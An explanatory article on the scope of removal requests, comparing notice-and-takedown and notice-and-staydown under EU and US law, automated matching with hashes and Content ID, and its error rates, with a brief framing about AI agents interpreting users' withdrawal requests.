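# Notice-and-takedown, notice-and-staydown and the scope of withdrawal requests to AI agents

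## What a removal request can cover

In a removal request, someone asks an online service to stop making something available, such as a photograph, a song or a false accusation. Since the late 1990s, legislatures in the United States and Europe have attached legal consequences to these requests, but they and the courts have disagreed about how much a single request covers.

Suppose a woman asks a website to "take that photo of me down." Her request could cover only the post in front of her, or also other copies of the file on the site, a version cropped by another user, and any future posting of the picture. An operator that removes only the one post can act quickly but may leave her little better off.

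On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement claimed that a woman was offering sexual services, which she said was false, and it included her telephone number and photographs of her without her consent. She complained, and Russmedia deleted the advertisement within an hour, but it had already appeared on other websites, where it stayed up. This account comes from *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the *Russmedia* ruling.

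AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as sending email or deleting files, raise the same question. They act repeatedly and across many accounts, so when a user withdraws a permission ("delete that", "stop", "don't do that again"), the agent has to decide which items, accounts and later occasions the request covers.

### Four degrees of scope

The scope of a request is the set of items, places, times and actors that it covers. For the items, there are four degrees:

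| Degree | What "that photo" refers to | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Named item | The post at the address she gave | Delete one post |
| Identical copies | The same picture, with no relevant change, anywhere on the service | Search the service for matches |
| Equivalent content | Versions that differ in form but convey essentially the same unlawful message | Search, then judge whether each difference matters |
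| Future recurrences | Any later posting | Check new uploads for as long as the duty lasts |

A duty limited to the named item is location-based, meaning that it covers content at a particular place, usually a web address. The wider duties are content-based and cover the content wherever it appears. Software can find identical copies with little computation by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from files. It can also catch many crops and re-encodings with fingerprints, which are codes built to survive such edits. Judging whether content is equivalent is harder. A crop of the photograph is an easy case, but a newspaper might print the whole advertisement to expose the fraud, and the same picture would then carry a different message.

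The fourth degree overlaps with the others because an order against future postings must still specify whether it covers exact copies or anything similar. Time is therefore a separate dimension, and a request can cover existing postings, future ones, or both.

Removal requests also differ in the territory they cover. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, an authority's order against illegal content may extend only as far geographically as its objective strictly requires (Council of the European Union, 2022). Regulators have sometimes wanted broader removal. *Comments of Annemarie Bridy and Daphne Keller* (2017), a submission to the US Copyright Office, cites French regulators who wanted Google to remove information worldwide under European privacy law, regardless of other countries' laws on free expression.

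The Digital Services Act encourages people to settle disputes without the intermediary where they can, and otherwise to approach the provider that is technically able to act against the specific item. A request to Russmedia does not by itself oblige the other websites to do anything. The request also leaves open whether Russmedia should watch only the account that placed the advertisement or everyone who uses the marketplace, a choice that matters a good deal in EU law.

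### Why platforms act on notices

The woman in the Romanian case could hardly sue the advertiser, because nobody had identified them, whereas the marketplace was a known company with a registered office. People send notices to platforms partly for this practical reason and partly because platforms can be legally liable for what their users post.

That risk was severe in American copyright law because liability for infringement is strict, meaning it does not depend on fault. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report* (2020) describes an internet industry in the 1990s that faced potentially crippling claims over its users' conduct. Congress responded in 1998 with safe harbours, which protect a platform from liability for users' content if it meets set conditions. Band (2016), writing for the Association of Research Libraries, quotes Judge Leval's description of the arrangement as a compromise.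 Services took on a duty to remove infringing works promptly on notice. In return, they were not liable for infringements they did not know about and did not have to search their systems for more.

The EU adopted a similar bargain in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and applied it to illegal content generally, from pirated films to defamation. The rule is now in the Digital Services Act. A hosting service is not liable for what a user stores there unless it has actual knowledge that the content is illegal and fails to act "expeditiously" to remove it or disable access. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent can take the place of actual knowledge. Erik Tuchtfeld, in Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025), contrasts this with section 230 of the US Communications Act, which protects American platforms from almost any kind of liability for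 users' content. Copyright is among the exceptions, which is why so much of the American debate about takedown has concerned copyright.

The outcome then depends on what counts as knowledge. A host does not acquire it merely by being aware that people use the service for illegal material. Under the Digital Services Act, the host's notice system must make it easy for the sender to explain why the content is illegal and to give its exact electronic location, such as the URL. A notice with these details gives the host knowledge only of the specific item concerned, and only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. US trademark law has no comparable statute, but Goodyear describes a court-made rule, from *Tiffany v. eBay*, that similarly requires removal upon specific knowledge of infringement.

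Suppose the woman reports post A, and post B on the same site contains the same photograph. The host now knows about A but may not know about B, and if it does not, it keeps its safe harbour for B. The typical notice is narrow in scope because the host's protection depends on what it knows.

A notice is also weaker than an order. The safe harbour only determines when a host cannot be liable, so a host that believes a post is lawful may leave it up and defend that view in court, though deleting it is safer. Courts can go further than a notice can. The E-Commerce Directive preserves their power to issue injunctions that require "the termination or prevention of any infringement", and the Digital Services Act repeats this wording. Prevention covers future infringements, and many of the European disputes over wider scope began with such an injunction.

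### Takedown and staydown

Notice-and-takedown requires a platform to remove the specific item that a notice identifies. Under notice-and-staydown, the platform must also keep the same or similar content from reappearing. Canada's copyright law has a weaker model, "notice and notice", under which the intermediary passes the complaint on to the user and need not remove anything. *Will Notice and Notice Survive?* compares this model with the other two.

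"Staydown" covers several different duties. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, proposed to the U.S. Copyright Office that a host, once notified, should take reasonable measures against the same user reposting the same work, and should also take down all infringing copies that match identifying details from the rightsholder. Standeford (2017), in *Split Over DMCA Safe Harbour Continues To Roil US Copyright Office Reform*, describes a broader duty for services to police their own networks and other sites for further uses of the content. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, complained in the same debate that nobody agreed on what the word meant. The complaint was fair, since a rule against one user's exact reposts is closer to ordinary takedown than to a rule against every similar upload by anyone.

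### The EU ban on general monitoring

European law limits how far staydown can go. Under Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive, now Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, states may not impose on intermediaries a general obligation to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. According to the directive's recitals, on EUR-Lex, this ban covers only obligations "of a general nature" and allows monitoring "in a specific case", including under orders from national authorities. The recitals also let states require hosts to apply reasonable duties of care to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activity.

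A platform may have to check all its content to find one specific item. If a court orders a marketplace to block one photograph, for example, the marketplace must compare every incoming picture with it. Angelopoulos and Senftleben (2021), in *An Endless Odyssey?*, trace much of the confusion in this field to a failure to distinguish monitoring specific content from monitoring *for* specific content. An earlier version of the study, *The Odyssey of the Prohibition on General Monitoring Obligations*, contains a strict test, under which monitoring becomes general as soon as the platform must screen all its content, however precisely the order defines the target. To be lawful under this test, a duty must have "double specificity", meaning that it must specify both the protected material and the potential infringers. An order to block the photograph from one named account would therefore pass,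 but an order to block it from all accounts would not.

*Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) suggests that checking uploads against a database of known child abuse images might count as specific monitoring, even though the check runs on every upload. On that view, the duty is specific because the list of targets is closed. The directive's wording supports either this reading or the view that checking every upload is general monitoring. Which reading is chosen largely determines whether a staydown duty covering all users is possible in Europe.

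The *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 made the boundary less clear. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the marketplace was a controller, a body responsible for personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before publication, it must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must refuse the advertisement unless another exception in the GDPR applies. It must also take security measures against the unlawful copying of such advertisements to other sites. The safe harbour does not exempt it from these duties, which go beyond staydown because they apply before anyone has complained.

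The Court added that such duties are not general monitoring but, as Woods points out, did not explain why. She regards the search for sensitive data as more open-ended than a check against known images. Tuchtfeld is blunter in a Verfassungsblog essay, treating the judgment as in effect a general monitoring obligation. Tuchtfeld is persuasive on the mechanics, since it is hard to see how a marketplace could pick out the sensitive advertisements without examining the rest. It is less certain how far the ruling extends. Woods stresses that it rests on sensitive data, while Tuchtfeld finds nothing in the reasoning that would confine it to marketplaces.

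### The case for and against staydown

People who want content gone complain that takedown never ends. Neil Fried of the Motion Picture Association of America, whom Band quotes, called it "a relentless game of Whac-A-Mole", in which the same parties repost the same material and the owner must report it each time. Paul Vixie, a commenter in the U.S. Copyright Office study, argued that under staydown a rightsholder would still have to watch many services and complain to each, a heavy but finite burden, while under takedown the burden is "effectively infinite". It falls hardest on individual creators, who have no staff to send notices. In the Romanian woman's case, the Court of Justice accepted that effective deletion may be impossible once personal data like hers is online.

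The Copyright Office found that rightsholders sometimes conflate two problems. The first is sites built in bad faith to generate a new address for a file whenever the old one stops working. Courts already tend to deny these sites the safe harbour, so a staydown rule would add little. The second is ordinary users who repeatedly upload the same work to a legitimate service. On services as large as YouTube, where users were uploading more than 500 hours of video a minute in 2019, the Office considered some repeat uploading inevitable without filtering or active monitoring.

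Filtering is what the other side objects to. Platforms and civil-liberties groups argue that staydown in practice means automatic filters, and that filters cause overblocking, the removal of lawful content along with unlawful content. According to Bridy and Keller, no algorithm can carry out the contextual analysis that identifies fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Even a complete copy can be lawful: US courts have accepted the home recording of entire television programmes and the publication of a company's entire emails. Licences cause a further problem, because a platform often cannot tell which uploader has permission. Bridy and Keller also cite a reported cost of $60 million for YouTube's matching system, which no small competitor could afford, and they warn that governments will want to use any filter, once it exists, for censorship. (Keller had earlier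 worked for Google, which also helped to fund the Stanford centre behind the work; the submission discloses both ties.)

Some rightsholders offered to limit staydown to identical or full-length copies, but platforms rejected even that, arguing that a full copy may be lawful too. The Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress struck in 1998 had tilted "askew", but it declined to recommend staydown without significant further study because much of the evidence on both sides was anecdotal or conflicting.

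The objection from context is weaker for some material. Bridy and Keller themselves set child abuse images apart, because those are illegal in any context, so a filter that finds an exact copy doesn't need to assess how it is used. The photographs in the Romanian advertisement are a harder case. Nothing suggests that they were intimate, and a filter that blocked every identical copy would also stop the woman from using one as her own profile picture.

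## United States copyright law: a notice covers the location it names

American copyright law does not require a host to filter out new copies of works it has removed. If a removed work turns up at a second address, the owner normally has to send a second notice. Congress created the safe harbours in 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added section 512 to the Copyright Act. The wording allows a broader reading, which a few courts adopted, but most have tied the host's duties to specific items.

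### What a notice must contain

Section 512(c) sets the rules for hosts (govinfo, *Title 17*). The notice must be in writing and go to the host's designated agent. It must include a signature, contact details and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she is authorised to act for the owner.

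The other two elements determine the scope. A photographer who finds one of her pictures on a hosting site must identify both the work, which is the photograph, and the infringing material, which is the copy she wants removed. She must also give information "reasonably sufficient" for the host to locate that copy. The site may hold fifty copies of the photograph, so naming the photograph does not identify which copy the host must remove.

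An owner who leaves out the location may also lose the notice as evidence, because a court cannot use a seriously defective notice to show that the host knew about the infringement. The host has to help the owner correct a notice only if the notice already identifies the work and the material and includes contact details.

The rules for other services are even narrower. A notice to a search engine must identify the link to be removed, and the linked page stays up. A service that keeps temporary copies of web pages has to act on a notice only if the original is already offline or a court has ordered the original's removal.

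### Removal and restoration

Once a valid notice arrives, the host must act "expeditiously". Congress set no fixed deadline, and courts look at the circumstances of each case, an approach the U.S. Copyright Office largely supports. A host that removes material in good faith is not liable to anyone for doing so, even if the material turns out to be lawful. When a host removes a user's material because of a notice, however, it keeps this protection only if it promptly tells the user and gives them a way to object.

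The user can object by sending a counter-notice. It must identify the removed material and where it appeared, and state under penalty of perjury that the user believes the removal was a mistake. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the complainant has sued the user. The Copyright Office thinks this period keeps lawful speech offline for too long but also gives copyright owners too little time to prepare a federal lawsuit.

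Restoration is as narrow as removal, since a counter-notice restores one item in one place. It does not settle whether other people may post the same picture. A staydown rule would need a way to settle that, or a user who had successfully contested the removal of one copy might find the next one blocked.

### Monitoring and court orders

Under section 512(m), the safe harbours do not depend on a service "monitoring its service or affirmatively seeking facts indicating infringing activity". This rule only defines what a service must do to keep its protection, unlike the European ban on general monitoring. Hosts may still filter, as YouTube does with its matching system, Content ID.

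The clause has one exception, which requires services to accommodate "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify or protect works. A technology qualifies only if it is developed through an open process with broad agreement between copyright owners and service providers, and none has qualified so far.

American courts have less room than European ones to widen a host's duties by injunction. Under section 512(j), a court may order a protected host to block infringing material at a particular site or to close named accounts. It may also grant other relief necessary to prevent infringement of specified material "at a particular online location", if no comparably effective remedy would burden the host less. Each of these orders is tied to a location or an account. According to the Copyright Office, courts have treated them as adding little to ordinary takedown, an approach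 that may be narrower than Congress intended.

### The "representative list"

One provision suggests a wider scope. If a single notice covers several works at "a single online site", the owner may supply a representative list of them. The congressional committees gave the example of an unauthorised internet jukebox, where the owner would not have to name every song. The Copyright Office thinks Congress may have expected the host to also remove infringing works that were not on the list.

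But the list shortens only the description of the works, and the next clause still requires information that will locate the material. Rightsholders say the list is pointless if they must supply an address for every file. Platforms answer that without addresses they would have to search their own systems, which section 512(m) does not require, and then guess which copies were licensed.

Most courts have sided with the platforms. In *Arista Records v. MP3Board* (2002), a federal court in New York rejected a list of artists' names but accepted printouts of the site's own pages on which the record companies had marked 662 links. The committees had given the address of a web page as only one example of sufficient information, but many courts have required an address, often that of the individual file.

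Leaving aside decisions overturned on appeal, the Copyright Office found only two that accepted a representative list. In *ALS Scan v. RemarQ* (2001), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed an owner to identify two sites and state that virtually all the images there were its own. A district court went further in *Venus Fashions v. ContextLogic* (2017). The shopping site Wish had removed 17,035 images after a complaint that did not give an address for each. The court found that Wish had reason to know of the remaining images, of others that would appear later, and of slightly altered versions. The court saw no conflict between a routine search and section 512(m). This comes close to a staydown duty covering equivalent content, but it is one trial court's ruling and goes against most of the case law.

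### "Red flag" knowledge

As in the EU, a host can lose its protection without receiving any notice. This happens if it leaves material up when it knows that the material infringes or is aware of facts from which infringement is "apparent" (red-flag knowledge). If a general awareness of piracy were enough, hosts would in effect have a duty to search, because every large host knows that some of its users infringe.

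*Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) rejected that reading. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that both kinds of knowledge must concern specific infringements, even though YouTube's staff had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of its streams contained copyrighted material. The court reasoned, as Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, that a host that had to act on general awareness would first have to search for the infringing items, which section 512(m) does not require. Actual knowledge depends on what the host itself believed, and red-flag knowledge depends on whether the facts it knew would have made a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court still sent the case back for further consideration, partly because a YouTube founder had written a memo naming well-known television shows whose clips were on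 the site.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, followed in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital* (2013). Universal Music argued that the video site Veoh must have known it was infringing because it hosted music, a whole category of material for which it had no licence from the major labels. The court said this was too general. It also considered an email from Disney's chief executive telling a Veoh investor that the film *Cinderella III* was on the site. The email could not count as knowledge because it came from the copyright owner and did not meet the requirements for a notice, though the same message from an ordinary user might have been a red flag.

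When Veoh removed a video, a hash filter also removed identical files and blocked later uploads of them. The law did not require this limited form of staydown, nor did it require Veoh to extend the filter to other videos by the same artists.

In *Capitol Records v. MP3tunes* (2011), the trial court extended the duty to remove material to copies stored outside the addresses named in a notice. MP3tunes ran a search site for free music and gave users online "lockers" to store the songs they found. After the record company EMI complained, MP3tunes removed the links from its search site but left the songs in the lockers. The court held that it should also have removed the copies that users had taken from the reported addresses, because it could trace them to that source. For other songs, EMI had to supply further addresses.

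On appeal in 2016, the Second Circuit held that a jury could find red-flag knowledge for all Beatles songs on the service, not only for particular files, because the Beatles had not authorised digital sales in the relevant period and there was evidence that executives knew this. The same applied to major-label MP3s from before 2007. The court thought a duty with such clear limits did not amount to general monitoring. The ruling suggests that a category can be specific enough if every item in it is unlawful and the host can find the items without much investigation.

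Such categories are rare. In *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025), the same court considered videos that used well-known songs and that Vimeo's employees had seen and sometimes promoted. It held that this did not prove red-flag knowledge, even if the employees recognised the songs, because an ordinary employee is not an expert in music or copyright law and cannot be expected to know whether a user had a licence or a fair-use defence.

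The Copyright Office regards this case law as too strict. In *U.S. Copyright Office Responses to Additional Questions Regarding Section 512*, a letter to two senators after the Office's 2020 study, Strong (2020) put the distinction between actual and red-flag knowledge first among the points Congress should clarify, and the notice requirements second. Strong argued that some courts had in effect removed red-flag knowledge from the statute. But the *Vimeo* court faced a practical problem, because the same song can be lawful in one video and infringing in another.

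### Repeat infringers: a duty that follows the person

To qualify for any of the safe harbours, a service must also meet section 512(i), which requires it to adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating, "in appropriate circumstances", the accounts of repeat infringers. Because this duty concerns users rather than locations, a user who posts ten different films at ten addresses may lose the account, along with any lawful material in it. The termination does not stop someone else from uploading one of the same films, and the owner would have to report that copy too.

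The rule can prevent future infringements without anyone comparing files. It also covers internet access providers. Ochoa points out that these providers have nothing to take down. They do not store their subscribers' files, and the transfer has already happened by the time a notice arrives.

Congress did not define "repeat infringer". The access provider Cox Communications argued that the term meant someone whom a court had repeatedly found to infringe. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *BMG v. Cox* (2018), as Sunstein's *Cox Communications Makes Its Mark as the First Major Cable Provider* recounts, so a user can qualify without a court judgment. In *MP3tunes*, the Second Circuit added that the user need not know that the copying is unlawful. Strong favours a flexible standard, with fewer chances for someone who shares complete works than for someone whose home video has a song in the background.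 The letter also suggests that large services can more easily stop a particular user from reposting removed content or opening a new account. Requiring them to do so would create a staydown duty limited to one person.

A provider must enforce its policy to keep the safe harbour. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy, but its staff often let terminated customers return with their strikes reset to zero. One executive called the practice an "unwritten semi-policy". In *BMG*, the Fourth Circuit held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not use the safe harbour.

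### The Copyright Office on staydown

In its 2020 study, the Copyright Office did not recommend staydown, which it described as a fundamental shift in American policy. It first wanted evidence on free speech and competition, and on whether smaller services could buy effective filters at a reasonable price. It also advised waiting to see how EU countries applied Article 17, the new European rule on preventing future uploads.

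In the study, the Copyright Office was more sympathetic to owners about copies that already exist. It thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to require a separate notice for every address when several copies were already on the service. A middle position would require a host that receives one notice to search for existing copies but not to check later uploads. The Office did not go as far as recommending this, but it asked Congress to consider whether an owner must supply an address for each file.

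Both sides welcomed parts of the Copyright Office's study. Authors Alliance (2020), an organisation of authors who want their work to circulate widely, reports that publishers' and film studios' associations welcomed the finding that the law fails to protect creators. Authors Alliance's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Section 512* (2020) describes critics who thought the study favoured the copyright industry in almost every respect but were relieved that it had not proposed staydown. Band (2020), testifying to Congress for library associations, strongly agreed with what he called a recommendation that Congress not consider staydown, although the study had left the question open.

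### *Cox v. Sony*

The safe harbour matters to a platform only if the platform could be liable without it. The Supreme Court changed when a platform can be liable in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026.

Sony and other music companies had sued Cox in 2018 over subscribers who shared music through BitTorrent, a system for exchanging files directly between users. They relied on more than 163,000 notices from a monitoring firm, MarkMonitor, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). Cox had terminated fewer than 100 users for copyright abuse in two years, according to Haynes Boone's *Federal Jury Slams Cox Communications with $1 Billion Verdict for Copyright Infringement*. The music companies pointed out that Cox readily disconnected customers who did not pay their bills.

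The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the two grounds on which a jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant who profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Fourth Circuit threw out that part of the verdict because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. Contributory liability, as lower courts then understood it, applied to a defendant who knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict on that ground but ordered a new trial on damages.

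The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the two ways an owner can show this intent: the provider "affirmatively" induced the infringement, or it "sold a service tailored to infringement". Cox had done neither, because it had not promoted piracy and internet access has many lawful uses. Continuing to serve particular customers it knew would infringe was not enough to make it liable.

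According to Ochoa, federal appeals courts had used the test of knowledge plus material contribution for more than 50 years. A notice mattered under that test because it gave the platform knowledge, and a platform that knew and did nothing risked liability. After *Cox*, knowledge alone no longer creates that risk.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable because it lacked the necessary intent. She objected to limiting contributory liability to two forms, since earlier cases had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting. She also thought the majority had upset the bargain Congress made in 1998. She wrote that access providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to comply with the DMCA. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that under such a rule the safe harbour would not "do anything at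 all".

The majority replied that the DMCA creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. The text supports this, because under section 512(l) a provider's failure to qualify for a safe harbour does not count against its other defences. Sotomayor is more persuasive about the statute's purpose, however, because the bargain is worth less to a company that no longer needs the protection.

### Do platforms still have a reason to honour notices?

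Mass Law Blog argues that a provider can now ignore takedown notices without risking contributory liability, as long as it does not actively promote infringement. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* likewise asks why a company would need additional defences if it was never liable.

Others welcome the result. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) argues that incentives to fight piracy remain. It also repeats a warning from the US government's lawyer that broad liability would push providers to disconnect accounts based on allegations, cutting off lawful users as well. This is another form of the overblocking problem, since a household that shares one connection can lose it because of one person's downloads. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, criticise the majority's treatment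 of precedent and of the word "intent", but urge critics not to overlook the larger picture.

The pessimists are more convincing about access providers than about hosts. Cox, an access provider, stored nothing and charged a flat fee. A host stores the infringing file and may earn advertising revenue each time someone opens it, which gives a copyright owner a better starting point for a claim of vicarious liability, an issue the Supreme Court did not rule on. Hosts that operate in Europe also need a notice system there. Still, the new test for contributory liability applies beyond access providers, and the Congressional Research Service expects it to make claims against online platforms generally harder.

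If hosts keep removing material mainly by choice, they will also have more freedom to decide how much to remove. A platform could block every identical copy or require a separate notice for each address, and the statute would give a copyright owner little leverage to change that policy.

### Reform proposals in Congress

Congress has barely changed section 512 since 1998. The last amendment, in 2010, deleted a phrase about keeping the directory of designated agents in electronic and hard-copy form. In December 2020, Senator Thom Tillis circulated a discussion draft that would have moved the law from notice-and-takedown to notice-and-staydown, but it was not enacted.

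After *Cox*, the Congressional Research Service outlined two options for lawmakers. They could add a standard for contributory liability to the Copyright Act, defining what knowledge or intent it requires. Or they could change the DMCA, either by giving services new incentives to comply or by making some of its conditions mandatory. The second option matters for any future staydown rule because, if staydown were only a condition of the safe harbour, a platform with little liability to fear could decline to meet it. Ochoa doubts that Congress can agree on a bill that satisfies the major interest groups.

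Two bills from 2025, the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act in the House and the Block BEARD Act in the Senate, would instead let courts order the blocking of foreign piracy sites. An order would block a whole site for American users, but its scope would still be based on location.

The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in April 2025 does contain a staydown duty. The bill would give people a right, separate from copyright, over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. To be protected from liability, a host of user uploads would have to remove a replica after a valid notice and remove later uploads that matched its digital fingerprint. The duty would cover matching uploads from any account and at any address, but a new replica of the same person would need a new notice. Because the bill would create its own liability for distributing replicas, *Cox* would not make the bill's safe harbour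 redundant.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 had already extended removal to identical copies of intimate images. Any of the pending bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

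## Automatic matching of copies: Content ID and the Take It Down Act

A large platform can remove every copy of something only if software can recognise the copies. The type of hash or fingerprint the software uses largely determines what the platform treats as a copy.

### How software recognises a copy

A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies, because identical files always produce the same hash and changing even one pixel of an image produces a different one. A match is almost certain to be correct, but a screenshot of a photograph, or a copy saved in another format, will not match the original even if it looks the same.

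Perceptual hashes, a type of fingerprint, tolerate such changes. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), they aim to give the same value to images that mean the same to a human viewer, despite rotation, cropping or conversion to greyscale. In practice the values often differ slightly, so the software measures the distance between them:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{number of positions at which the two hashes differ}}{\text{number of positions in each hash}}$$

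Each hash is a string of ones and zeros, so a distance of 0.1 means the two hashes differ at one position in ten. If the distance is below a threshold the platform has chosen, the software reports a match.

PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, produces hashes of 256 digits. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which many ordinary edits changed less than 10 per cent of a hash, while most pairs of different images differed by more than 30 per cent. For PDQ, that would be about 26 and 77 digits. A threshold near the lower figure will miss some edited copies, and one near the higher figure will match some unrelated pictures. Cropped copies are particularly hard to match because cropping removes part of the image and shifts the rest. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024),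 a survey, notes that cropped and edited files demand more of these algorithms.

Fingerprints for sound and video also use timing. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes Echoprint, an open-source tool that identifies music by the intervals between its beats. Because the pattern runs through the whole recording, such a system can recognise an excerpt, which an ordinary file hash cannot.

None of these methods can detect a licence or a fair-use defence, or show that the person who supplied the original for comparison owned it. A platform can therefore block lawful material even when its software has matched the right work.

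### Content ID

YouTube launched Content ID, a staydown system created by contract, in 2007, the year Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Under their agreements with YouTube, rightsholders supply reference recordings, declare which rights they hold in which countries, and choose in advance what happens when an upload matches. They can block the video, or leave it online and either take its advertising revenue or track its audience.

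Content ID can match more than identical copies. According to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), the software first compares the sound of an upload with known recordings. If it finds no match, it compares the melody. A person who records their own version of a song may therefore receive a claim from the song's publisher.

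TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the main figures from YouTube's latest transparency report. Content ID generated 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. These made up 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on the site, and most involved no human decision. Only 4,454 rightsholders actively used the system, compared with 295,531 who sent requests through the public web form. In more than 90 per cent of claims, the rightsholder took the revenue and left the video up.

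Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51 per cent of the total, and won 67.42 per cent of the disputes.

### Why the dispute rate is not the error rate

An uploader disputes a wrong claim only if they notice it, understand it and think it worth the effort. Most claims leave the video online, and a small channel may lose only negligible advertising revenue. Persisting is also risky because the claimant can respond with a formal takedown request, and the channel receives a copyright strike if that request succeeds.

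The success rate is also hard to interpret. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant does not answer a dispute within 30 days. An uploader can therefore win against a correct claim because the owner did not respond. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 claims in which rightsholders approved 8 disputes and let the other 21 expire. But YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the claimant when the claimant upholds their own claim, which is weak evidence that the claimant was right. Uploaders who then appealed won 75 per cent of the time.

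Multiplying the two published percentages shows that roughly 0.35 per cent of all claims, or about 8.7 million, ended in the uploader's favour. The true number of wrong claims could be lower if many correct claims lapsed, or much higher if few uploaders disputed wrong claims. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* treated the first edition of these statistics, in 2021, as proof that overblocking happens. That conclusion is sound, but the statistics cannot show how common overblocking is.

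An error can survive the appeals process. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that is in the public domain. YouTube removed the video, gave Shokin's channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), the company withdrew its claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. It had used its own automated takedown tool, so the case may not be in the Content ID figures. Without the reporter's email, a count based on appeals would have recorded the removal as justified.

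### Testing Content ID with known material

Researchers can measure errors more directly by uploading music whose legal status they already know. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos. They found that Content ID flagged 45 per cent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 per cent of those it should have flagged.

The draft by Arnórsson and colleagues gives more detail on the experiment, though its figures may still change. The researchers uploaded 4,000 videos containing extracts from protected recordings. Content ID claimed 2,186 of them and named the right work in 97.9 per cent of those cases. The researchers also uploaded 790 videos of classical music that nobody should have been able to claim, because the compositions were in the public domain and the recordings had open licences that YouTube's rules exclude from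 Content ID. The system still claimed 359 of these videos. It usually identified the composition correctly but always named the wrong recording. For example, it might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's recording from 2010.

The 45 per cent figure for wrongful claims is the error rate for openly licensed recordings of Bach, which are a minority of uploads, so it does not mean that nearly half of all Content ID claims are wrong. Some of the missed recordings may not be matching failures, because some owners do not use Content ID and others may choose not to make claims. The system flagged about 90 per cent of recordings from the major labels but only about half of the others.

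Bechtold and colleagues attribute the wrongful claims to "copyright trolls", who claim works they have no right to. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes one such case, in which someone used a distributor's access to Content ID to make claims against the folk singer Murphy Campbell over songs that had been in the public domain for more than a century. A more precise fingerprint would not have helped Campbell, because the fault was in the claim of ownership.

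The researchers also blame the major labels' advantage on YouTube's rules for access to Content ID. YouTube restricts access because of abuse, and its figures partly support that reason. In 2025 its reviewers judged that more than 6 per cent of removal requests sent through the public form probably contained a false claim of ownership, and the rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher for that form than for its other removal tools. Giving every independent musician access to Content ID would probably catch more unlicensed copies, but it would also let more people make false claims automatically.

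### Errors in takedown notices

Ordinary notices, which software often writes, also contain mistakes. The most detailed study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), examined notices from May to October 2013 in Lumen, a public archive of removal requests. The archive held 288,675 notices from that period, containing more than 108 million individual requests, because one notice can list hundreds of web addresses.

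The researchers drew a random sample of over 1,800 requests, which legally trained reviewers checked by hand. The reviewers had substantive questions about 28.4 per cent of them. One in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the work named in the notice, which implied about 4.5 million such mistakes across the six months. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use. A questionable request was not necessarily unlawful or wrong, because it might only have described the work too vaguely.

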